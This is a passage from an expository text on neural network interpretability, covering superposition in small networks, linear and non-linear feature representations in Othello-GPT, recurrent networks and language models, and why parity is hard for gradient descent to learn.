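
The two-neuron solution was also hard to learn. It used the fewest neurons, but gradient descent reached solutions with more neurons more easily. Rick and Kyle found the two-neuron solution reliably when they used leaky ReLUs, which output a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero, and started the names with negative scores. Without the negative starting scores, training tended to get stuck in local minima, and they needed either the noise from small batches or an aggressive learning-rate decay schedule.

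### The same mixture in a network with sixteen neurons

The post describes one six-neuron network and doesn't report how often repeated training gives the same mixture. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives better evidence that the mixture is typical. Its task was almost the same. Sixteen yes/no inputs were sorted into eight pairs, and a network with sixteen hidden neurons had to answer yes if both inputs of any pair were on. Unlike in the name task, between two and six inputs were on at once.

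Adler and Shavit had earlier designed a network for such tasks by hand, and the question was whether training would produce something similar. In their design, which they call feature channel coding, each pair of inputs has its own set of neurons, called its code. Both inputs have the same positive weights on those neurons, and each neuron computes the AND separately. Codes overlap, but no two share many neurons.

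The trained weights looked like noise until the researchers put the two inputs of each pair side by side and separated the neurons by the sign of their output weights. Among neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights, as in the hand-built network. One pair used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and another used 0, 6, 8 and 14. Among neurons with negative output weights, the two inputs tended to have opposite weights. Those neurons fire when only one input of a pair is on, which is again the method of cancelling names. Adler and colleagues say this outcome was typical of the random pairings they tried.

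If paired inputs have either equal or opposite weights on each neuron, their weights should match once the signs are removed. A simple program that matched inputs in this way recovered nearly all the pairings from the first-layer weights alone, if the network had seen enough examples to learn the task. This is good evidence for the pattern, but it doesn't show which of the two methods a network relied on more, because the program would succeed either way.

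The mixture seems to depend partly on the data. In these experiments, half of the training examples were true, and about half of the neurons had negative output weights. When 90% of the examples were true, very few neurons did. If Rick and Kyle showed their network all 64 combinations of names equally often, seven eighths of the examples were false, which would favor neurons that detect a mismatch.

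With sixteen neurons for eight pairs, the network could have given each pair its own neuron and avoided all interference, but it shared neurons anyway. Adler and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping one. If they are right, the number of weight settings that compute a feature is a better predictor of what the network learns in this case than the neatness of the design.

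The trained networks used their neurons far less efficiently than the hand-built name network. The researchers tested hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons on a harder version of the task, in which each condition required four inputs instead of two, and increased the number of conditions. The networks began to make errors on the training data once there were about as many conditions as hidden neurons.

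### When do trained networks compute in superposition?

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, which takes two neurons per input because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, training produced exactly this arrangement. They then gave a network 100 inputs and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 inputs at two neurons each. When every input was always nonzero, each neuron served one input. As the inputs became sparser, more neurons served several, and when each input was nonzero only 0.1% of the time, all of them did.

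Some of the shared neurons worked in a way few people would have designed. One kind reads two inputs with the weights 2 and −½ and passes its activation to their outputs with the weights ½ and 2. Each input reaches its own output at the right strength, since 2 × ½ = 1. But the first input also adds 4 to the second output, while the second input adds only ¼ to the first output. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero whenever the first input is active, and the final ReLU turns it into zero. This replaces two moderate errors with one large error that the network can remove.

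A low loss can make a network appear to compute in superposition when it doesn't. In 2025, Braun and colleagues published a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, a task they called compressed computation. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.083 per input. Theirs had a lower loss, about 0.06, according to the 2025 forum version of a paper that re-examined it.

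In that paper, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network had a residual connection, a path that adds the input directly to the output. A fixed random matrix spread the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions and its transpose read them back, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons therefore had to fit

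ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the correction for the leak. The researchers trained a simpler network directly on this target, so that they could change M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.083. A network trained with the leak lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it, so the leak was not merely helping gradient descent to find a good solution. They also built weights by hand from M alone. These beat the simple baseline too, but not by as much as the trained weights, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point out that the curves come from single runs, without error bars.

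The same task does produce computation in superposition if the loss changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. A network might have errors of 1 and 0 on two outputs, or errors of 0.8 on both. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error favors getting one output right and ignoring the other. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new loss favors spreading the error across both outputs.

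With squared error, the network again computed half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest. With every error exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, it computed all 100 about equally well. Five to seven neurons encoded each input, and each neuron helped encode ten to twelve inputs. To test whether the network relies on these codes, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced to the neurons that encode another. The largest output was then always the one for the second input.

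They also built networks by hand with the same kind of code and only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a code, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. The best had 1.12 times the loss of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half of the inputs. So training produced nearly what a person would build here, but only under a loss that penalises large errors heavily. Sharing can also occur under squared error, as it did in the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues. Those networks had a bias and a ReLU on each output to filter out interference, which may be why sharing reduced their loss.

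Storing features seems less demanding. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, used squared error to train networks to compress and restore 10,000 sparse features. The networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, although narrow ones dropped some features entirely.

Even when a trained network shares neurons, it may not share them in the way the theory proposes. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network, typically with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, or 4,950 ANDs in total. Three inputs were on at a time. A published construction for this problem sets most weights to zero, so that each neuron takes input from only a few of the 100. Each trained neuron instead had nonzero weights for all of them. These weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25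 for the rest, assigned apparently at random.

The AND of two inputs comes from comparing groups of neurons. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs ignored, neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 when both inputs are on, and all others output 0. When only one input is on, every neuron with a positive weight for that input outputs 0.15, regardless of its other weight. The output adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs and multiplies the result by four. The 0.15s cancel, so the result is 0 when only one input is on, and the 0.25 becomes 1 when both are. Newgas calculates that averaging over so many neurons gives less error than the published construction when few inputs are on. The published construction's sparse weights made it easier to prove a bound on the error, but that is no reason to expect gradient descent to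 produce them.

### Comparing hand-built weights with trained ones

In most of these experiments, researchers build a solution by hand, train a network with the same architecture and compare the weights. The hand-built network proves that the architecture can express the solution, and it gives a prediction about particular weights. Accuracy alone can't show which of Rick and Kyle's two designs a trained network uses, because both classify all 64 combinations correctly. A low loss misled researchers in the compressed-computation case for a similar reason.

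The method's weakness is that it only tests for solutions someone has thought of. Rick and Kyle at first assumed that the trained network relied entirely on superposition. If they had only searched it for neurons like those in their hand-built network, they would have found a couple and could have concluded that it used their design. They discovered the cancelling pairs because they also examined the neurons that didn't match.

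One safeguard is to measure how much of the trained network the hand-built one leaves unexplained, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did by comparing losses. The remainder can be large. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applied a statistical test for linked groups of neurons to hand-built and trained networks of the same architecture. In one architecture, the test found between 13 and 23 groups in the hand-built network, depending on the set of inputs, and between 32 and 365 in the trained one. The researchers could explain only the groups in the hand-built network.

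## The Othello board: are learned features stored as directions?

Researchers can compare trained weights with hand-built ones only if someone knows how to build the network. For larger networks, they usually pick a feature the task seems to require and look for it in the activations. A network trained on the board game Othello became a well-known test of whether such features are stored as directions.

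In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current color of the disc on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on such lists. A transformer keeps one activation vector for each item in a sequence. Each layer adds to every vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier items. This network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its input was a sequence of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move, and its only task was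 to predict a legal next move. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a board.

After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on the square C5, a quarter of the possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unseen games.

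### Black or white?

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were right about 77% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which was only slightly better than the 71% to 73% they achieved on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLUs reached 98% on the trained network but never exceeded 75% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

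They then tested whether the network uses this representation. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output changed to a different state for one chosen square, and repeated this in each of the later layers. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, because its predictions changed to match the legal moves on the new board.

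### Mine or yours?

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network and changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
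| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the contrast as 62–75% accuracy against 99%. Those figures come from Nanda and colleagues, whose black-or-white probes did somewhat worse than the original ones, but the improvement is large over either set of black-or-white probes.

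A little algebra explains it. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's color, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t.

A disc that keeps its color is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If the network has one direction for whether the disc is mine (m) and another for whose turn it is (t), then reading the color means computing the XOR of the two. The non-linear probes succeeded because a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR, which a linear probe cannot.

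This account also fits the score of the original linear probes. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that could tell which squares were occupied, but had to guess the color of each disc, would be right on 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares. The linear probes had probably found little more than which squares were occupied.

In hindsight, "mine" is a natural feature for this task. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as mine or yours can find legal moves with the same weights on every turn. If it represented them as black or white, it would also have to account for whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention mechanism that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

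The new labels made it possible to edit the board with simple addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, the researchers added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction.

This edit left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the earlier gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the represented board with 0.02 errors. The researchers also found directions for "this move flipped the disc on this square", which nobody had expected the network to represent. Subtracting such a direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this feature too.

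The network's internal board does not explain everything it does, however. From about the middle of a game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network seems to combine several methods.

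### When is a new label fair?

Othello-GPT shows that a representation can look non-linear because the researcher probed for the wrong feature. But without some limit on which features researchers can propose, the claim that networks represent features linearly would be impossible to refute, since one can always respond to a failed probe by trying another label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

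The new label in Othello-GPT is justified because it led to further predictions. The researchers found the "mine" directions by training probes to read the board, without looking at how edits affected the moves. Adding those directions then changed the moves correctly, which there would be no reason to expect if the label had been chosen only to rescue the hypothesis.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of the features they use this way, and in the strong version, all or the vast majority. Othello-GPT is evidence for the weak version, but it can't establish the strong one, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show how networks store the rest.

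Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since any feature offered as a counterexample might not be one of the "some" it covers. They propose that a testable claim should specify the network, layer, feature and data, and whether it is about reading the feature or about the network's use of it. Results can vary widely with the data. Simple vector arithmetic on one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), but under 30% in a larger one.

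The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual definition combines two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the network adds the vectors of features that are present together and lengthens a feature's vector when that feature is more strongly present. Olah considers linearity much more important.

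A feature can have this property without being one-dimensional. Suppose a network represents the day of the week in a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, as

r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

The angle θ represents the day, and the length r represents how strongly it is present. Tuesday has its own direction, which a linear probe can find, even though there is no single "day of the week" direction. Olah argues that probing and vector addition therefore remain evidence for mathematical linearity even if some features have several dimensions.

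### Storing a sequence by size

A feature can also violate the mathematical property. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and stores all its information about earlier symbols in a single vector, the state. In these networks, learned gates control how much of the state each new symbol overwrites.

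The smallest networks stored the symbol at each position in the sequence at a different size, a scheme the researchers compare to the layers of an onion. The researchers had first expected each position to instead have its own subspace, meaning its own set of directions within the state.

Decimal digits show how this can work. We can store the digits 3, 7 and 5 in a single number:

3 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 3.75.

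To read the digits of 3.75, we take the whole part as the first digit, subtract it, multiply the rest by ten and repeat. To change the second digit from 7 to 2, we add 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5, which gives 3.25. No linear function of 3.75 returns the second digit, because all three digits are stored along the same direction.

Csordás and colleagues tested three descriptions of the state by editing it and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For the first, they looked for a separate subspace for each position and replaced its contents with those from another sequence. For the second, they did the same with subspaces for pairs of neighboring symbols. For the third, the onion scheme, they added to the state the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to position.

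| Dimensions of the state | Accuracy on the task | Edits by position | Edits by pairs | Onion edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear edits failed completely in the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeated almost every sequence correctly. The search method probably didn't cause the failure, because it found linear subspaces in equally small control networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input. The gates' behavior also supports the onion description. In a network with 64 dimensions, the gates closed gradually and all together, which stores each symbol at a smaller scale than the last. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, they closed sharply at different times, which reserves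 different dimensions for different positions.

Onion edits also worked in the large networks, where linear edits worked equally well or better. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the description behind it is the only correct one. The small networks are the convincing counterexample because the onion description worked there where the linear ones failed.

The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, so only the networks with 512 or more dimensions could have given every combination its own perpendicular direction. Those are also the networks in which edits by position mostly worked.

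*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves a more general result about space by separating storage from reading. Linear storage is the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier. Reading is linear if a dot product recovers each feature's strength, up to a small error. For example, the number 3.75 stores its digits linearly, but no dot product can recover each digit.

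Suppose a layer stores m features linearly and at most k of them are present at once. If the reader may be non-linear, a number of neurons on the order of

k log(m/k)

is enough. A linear reader needs at least on the order of

(k²/log k) log(m/k),

and k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of features present therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed in one case and nearly quadruples them in the other. With either kind of reader, a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, as the theory of superposition assumes. But linear reading becomes expensive when many features are present together, so a crowded network has a reason to give it up. The proof concerns only what networks can express, though.

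### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the claim that features are one-dimensional. They searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that they could not split into independent one-dimensional ones. To do this they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They found circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year lay in calendar order. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months. A circle can still be a linear representation by Olah's definition, so these results count against the claim that features are one-dimensional but do not refute mathematical linearity.

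It is less clear whether the circle is one continuous feature. Olah suggested testing whether a network places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favor a continuous feature over seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined this more closely and reached a different conclusion.

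They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that paired each of the seven days with 22 clock times. Early hours shifted the activations slightly around the circle towards the previous day, and late hours shifted them towards the next day. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

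Editing the activations supported the same conclusion. The researchers used sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model has to complete with an hour. Moving the activations along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the predicted time. Another direction, outside the circle, separated late times from early ones, and an equally large edit along it changed the prediction by one to two hours.

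The researchers also moved the activations around the whole circle in an early layer and measured how much the later layers changed. They changed little near each weekday but rapidly between weekdays. The stable regions extended outwards from the seven weekdays like spokes. This suggests seven features whose directions happen to form a circle. The changes were more gradual when the researchers edited a layer near the output, so the result depends partly on the layer. The experiment also tested only weekdays, and other circles may be continuous.

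If the days or months are separate features, we still need to explain why their directions form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on which words occur together. They split Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They then trained a small network to compress each list of words into fewer dimensions and restore it. Every feature was one-dimensional by design, since it recorded only whether a word was present.

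The twelve months nevertheless formed a circle. In the data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. When two words often occur together, overlapping directions do little harm, because each word's presence correctly raises the estimate for the other. This favors placing each month near its neighbors and far from months in the opposite season. "Christmas" ended up near "December" for the same reason. A linear reader could still recover the months, explaining 98% of the variance. With enough dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

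So a circle can arise from compressing correlated one-dimensional features, and its shape alone isn't evidence of a multidimensional feature. But some circles come from the calculation a network performs. Prieto and colleagues note that networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also form circles, even though no number in their data occurs with its neighbors more often than with other numbers. The compression network that Prieto and colleagues studied is also far simpler than a language model and does no calendar arithmetic, so we can't infer from it how the circles that Engels and colleagues found arose.

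### What makes linear features more likely?

The template argument is that features stored as directions are easy to compute and easy for the next layer to read. Lee and colleagues cite a similar suggestion, that networks may tend to retrieve information with little computation, but call it largely speculative. Other explanations are based on the training objective, the data and the calculation that follows.

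For the last layer of a language model, the training objective gives a fairly precise reason. The model assigns each possible next word y a vector u(y) and takes its dot product with the activations h. The softmax function then makes each word's probability proportional to the exponential of that dot product. For any two words, this gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The logarithm of the odds is therefore a linear function of the activations. The loss penalizes predictions that differ from the text, so training pushes the activations to make these odds accurate. If the context is about a woman, the activations have to reflect this along the direction u(queen) − u(king). According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues developed a full theory in 2024 in which the softmax and the loss promote linear representations of concepts.

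The argument applies only to the last layer, because earlier activations still pass through non-linear steps before they affect the odds. But Lee and colleagues observe that experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and that several of the non-linear cases come from the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

The data also seem to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on facts such as the capital of a country or the chief executive of a company. The question was whether a single linear map, plus a constant, could turn the activations for any country into those for its capital:

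h(capital) = W h(country) + b.

Such maps tended to exist for relations whose two parts often occurred together in the training data, but not for rarer ones. Country and capital had one, while company and chief executive didn't, although earlier research had found that models learn both relations well. So models with the same architecture can learn two kinds of facts but store only one of them in this linear form. This is only a correlation so far, because frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. The finding also concerns maps between activation vectors, which isn't quite the same as storing each feature as a direction.

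A network may also store a feature linearly because the next step of its calculation needs it in that form. Prieto and colleagues found an example in a network they trained to state where one American city lies relative to another, such as north-west. Subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's solves the problem, and a weighted sum can do this if the coordinates are stored linearly. The network learned coordinates that a linear probe could read even for cities left out of the probe's training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that carried the coordinates, and to 22% when they erased just those directions.

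Later layers can easily read features stored as directions, so a network is likely to store the features those layers need this way if it has room. But which kind of storage is easy to read depends on how the network reads it. The small recurrent networks solved their task without linear storage, perhaps because they produce one symbol per step and can unpack the state gradually.

Nobody yet knows how likely a learned feature is to be stored as a direction. Lee and colleagues list eleven papers with examples of linear features and six with counterexamples, but these counts don't show how common linear features are, because researchers choose which features to study and most of their tools can find only linear ones.

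Li and colleagues also could not have chosen which labels to try based on ease of reading, because a direction for "black" would have been just as easy to read as one for "mine".

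## Parity: easy to build, hard to train

The color of a disc in Othello-GPT is the XOR of two simpler features. Parity extends XOR to any number of bits, and is true when the number of ones is odd. It is the standard example of a feature that is easy to represent but hard to learn. A person can write down a small network that computes the parity of 100 bits, but ordinary training almost never produces one.

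### Two small networks for parity

A network can compute parity with a tree of XORs. We pair up the bits, take the XOR of each pair, and repeat with the results until one bit is left. Eight bits take four XORs, then two, then one, and n bits take n − 1 XORs in about log₂ n rounds. Each XOR needs two ReLU neurons, as in the hand-built network with the output h₁ − 2h₂, and the next layer's weights can absorb that subtraction. The parity of 128 bits therefore takes 254 neurons in seven hidden layers.

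A single hidden layer of n neurons is also enough, because parity depends only on how many ones there are. If s is that number,

parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

Three ones give 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and four ones give 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. For two bits, the formula is the XOR network again. No weight is larger than 2, and only the biases grow with n. Parity therefore needs few neurons, few layers and only small weights, so if ease of representation predicted learning, networks should learn it in training.

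### Training from near a known solution

Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested this with the tree. (They put the size of a shallow network at around 2ⁿ neurons, which is right for a lookup table, but the formula above needs only n.) They set the weights of a deep network by hand so that it computed parity exactly, added random noise to control how far from the solution training began, and then trained it. They tried inputs of 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. With 32 bits, they trained on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random inputs each.

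Training brought the error to zero when the network started from the hand-built weights plus a little noise. With more noise the error stayed high, and networks with ordinary random starting weights didn't learn parity at all. So the hand-built weights are a minimum of the loss, but gradient descent reaches it only when it starts nearby.

In a follow-up, Nye and Saxe also gave the network the right wiring by training only the weights that are nonzero in the tree. Training then succeeded from starting values somewhat farther from the tree's, but still failed from typical random ones.

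A shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. There are only 65,536 different 16-bit inputs, about as many as 66 of these batches contain, and the results were similar at every size. The choice of neuron may have contributed, however, because these networks used steep sigmoids, smoothed step functions whose gradient is close to zero over most of their range.

Nye and Saxe found a milder version of the problem with the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits a signal of n values into its frequencies. A single linear layer can do this with n² weights, while the fast algorithm needs only on the order of n log n, spread over several layers. Deep linear networks learned the fast algorithm only if they started close to it, even when trained with the exact gradient for unlimited data and a penalty that favored small weights. They ended up with dense weights when they started farther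 away. Training missed only the efficient solution here, whereas for parity it found no solution.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

A half-finished curve detector is already useful, because a template that covers part of a curve still responds more to curves than to other shapes. But a network that computes only part of a parity function does no better than guessing. If the label is the parity of 30 bits, a network that computes the parity of 29 of them is right half the time.

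Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah turned this into a general argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). It is easiest to follow if we write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a one. The parity of a set S of bits is then their product:

χ_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S.

If S and T are two different sets, every bit that belongs to both appears twice in the product χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) and drops out, since (±1)² = 1. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of the sets. If all inputs are equally likely, this product is +1 as often as −1, so its average is zero and the two parities are uncorrelated.

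Now suppose we train a network with output f(x) to match χ_S, using half the mean squared error as the loss. For any single weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the weight is

average of f(x)·g(x) − average of χ_S(x)·g(x).

The first term is the same for every target, so the gradient depends on S only through the second term, the correlation between g and the target parity.

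There are 2ⁿ sets of bits and so 2ⁿ parities. Because they are uncorrelated and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of them, the squares of g's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of g². If we choose the target at random, the expected square of the informative term is therefore

(average of g²) / 2ⁿ.

For 30 bits, this is about a billionth of the average of g², so the term itself is typically about 1/33,000 the size of g. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the random error in this estimate shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. To make the error as small as the informative term, a batch would need about a billion examples, roughly the number of different 30-bit inputs.

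The derivation holds for any number of neurons or layers. Every weight in a larger network gets the same weak signal, so adding neurons or layers doesn't help unless the number of weights becomes astronomical. Training also doesn't get easier after the first steps. For almost every target, the gradient is nearly the same, so the weights follow nearly the same path and later gradients are just as uninformative.

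Around 40 random examples nearly always contain enough information to identify S. Each example gives an equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to S, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations. Gradient descent can't exploit them because it works with averages over many examples. A method that has access only to approximate averages is called a statistical query algorithm, and no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn an arbitrary parity from uniform inputs.

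### Parities of a few bits

The informative term can be much larger if only a few bits matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50. The squares of g's correlations with these 19,600 parities still add up to at most the average of g², but that total is now spread over far fewer parities. The informative term can therefore typically be as large as 1/140 of the size of g. A batch of some tens of thousands of examples can reveal a term of that size, as can many smaller batches together.

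Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on such sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Accuracy stayed close to guessing for a long time, then rose abruptly. The weights on the relevant bits were already growing during this plateau, so the network was not searching at random, but this progress was not visible in the loss or accuracy. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unlearnable. However, the plateau lengthens quickly with the number of relevant bits k, because the number of candidate sets grows roughly as nᵏ.

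### The cost of symmetry

The argument so far applies to a target chosen at random. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) extends it to single targets by using a symmetry of the training procedure. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer takes every input. If all the starting weights in that layer are drawn independently from the same distribution, training treats all input bits alike. A procedure that can learn the parity of bits 1 to 25 can therefore learn the parity of any other 25 bits equally well. So learning one target is as hard as learning the whole family of targets produced by rearranging the inputs.

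Their theorem covers gradient descent with some noise in every step and a cap R on the size of the network's gradient. Let η be the step size, τ the noise, T the number of steps and ε the improvement we want over a trivial answer. The probability of achieving it is at most

(ηR / 2τ) · √(T·C) + C/ε,

where C measures how well any one function can correlate with the whole family. For parities, C is one divided by the number of candidate sets.

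| Relevant bits out of 50 | Candidate sets |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 25 | 126 trillion |
| 47 | 19,600 |
| 50 | 1 |

Suppose the noise is a thousandth of ηR and training runs for a million steps. With 25 relevant bits, the chance of any noticeable improvement is at most about 4%. With 3 relevant bits, the bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

The symmetry argument also doesn't rule out learning the parity of all 50 bits, because rearranging the bits leaves that parity unchanged. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that some fully connected networks with independent, symmetric starting weights can do at least slightly better than a trivial answer on parities that involve nearly all the bits. Symmetry therefore can't explain why Nye and Saxe's networks failed, since their target was always the parity of every bit. An explanation has to involve the functions that networks compute when training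 starts.

Depth doesn't help with the targets that symmetry does make hard. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that if a deeper fully connected network can make this kind of slight progress on a function of bits, a network with one hidden layer can too.

The same paper has a related result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The target is the sum of n inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. This depends only on how many inputs are +1, so one layer of ReLUs can compute it just as it computes parity. But normally distributed starting weights are also as likely to take any value as its negative, so a network that learned the sum would learn it equally well if someone had secretly flipped the signs of some inputs. Recovering those signs from noisy labels is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. If they are right, a fully connected network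 trained this way can't learn the sum from noisy labels in polynomial time.

All of this depends on ordinary starting weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà cite earlier work proving that a network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm when trained by stochastic gradient descent, if someone first designs memory and computation modules and builds them into its starting weights.

### What a simpler model must be able to do

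Malach and colleagues study the gap between representing and learning in another way, by asking what simpler models can approximate. In their definition, a simple class of models weakly approximates a set of targets if, for every target, some model in the class beats the trivial answer by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. The theorem that excludes the triangle wave shows that gradient descent can learn only targets that three-layer networks weakly approximate. Its assumptions include exact gradients and polynomially many weights and steps.

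That theorem can't explain why parity is difficult, because a network with a single hidden layer of n ReLUs can compute any given parity exactly. The relevant result for parity is about kernel methods instead of shallow networks. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of features from a fixed list. Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a set of targets if and only if some kernel method weakly approximates that set.

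A neural network can use different hidden neurons for each parity, while a kernel method must use the same list of features for all 2ⁿ parities. Each feature's squared correlations with the parities add up to a fixed total, so the features on a list of manageable length barely correlate with almost all of the parities. Having a small network that represents each target is therefore not enough for training to succeed. Some fixed set of features, chosen without knowledge of the target, must also correlate slightly with it.

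The "if" half of the theorem guarantees only that some statistical query algorithm succeeds, and that algorithm need not be gradient descent from ordinary starting weights.

### Parity in a transformer

In a transformer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. An average of the bits is the share of ones, which shows whether ones are in the majority but doesn't directly give parity. Researchers have nevertheless built transformers for parity by hand, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) reviews the attempts.

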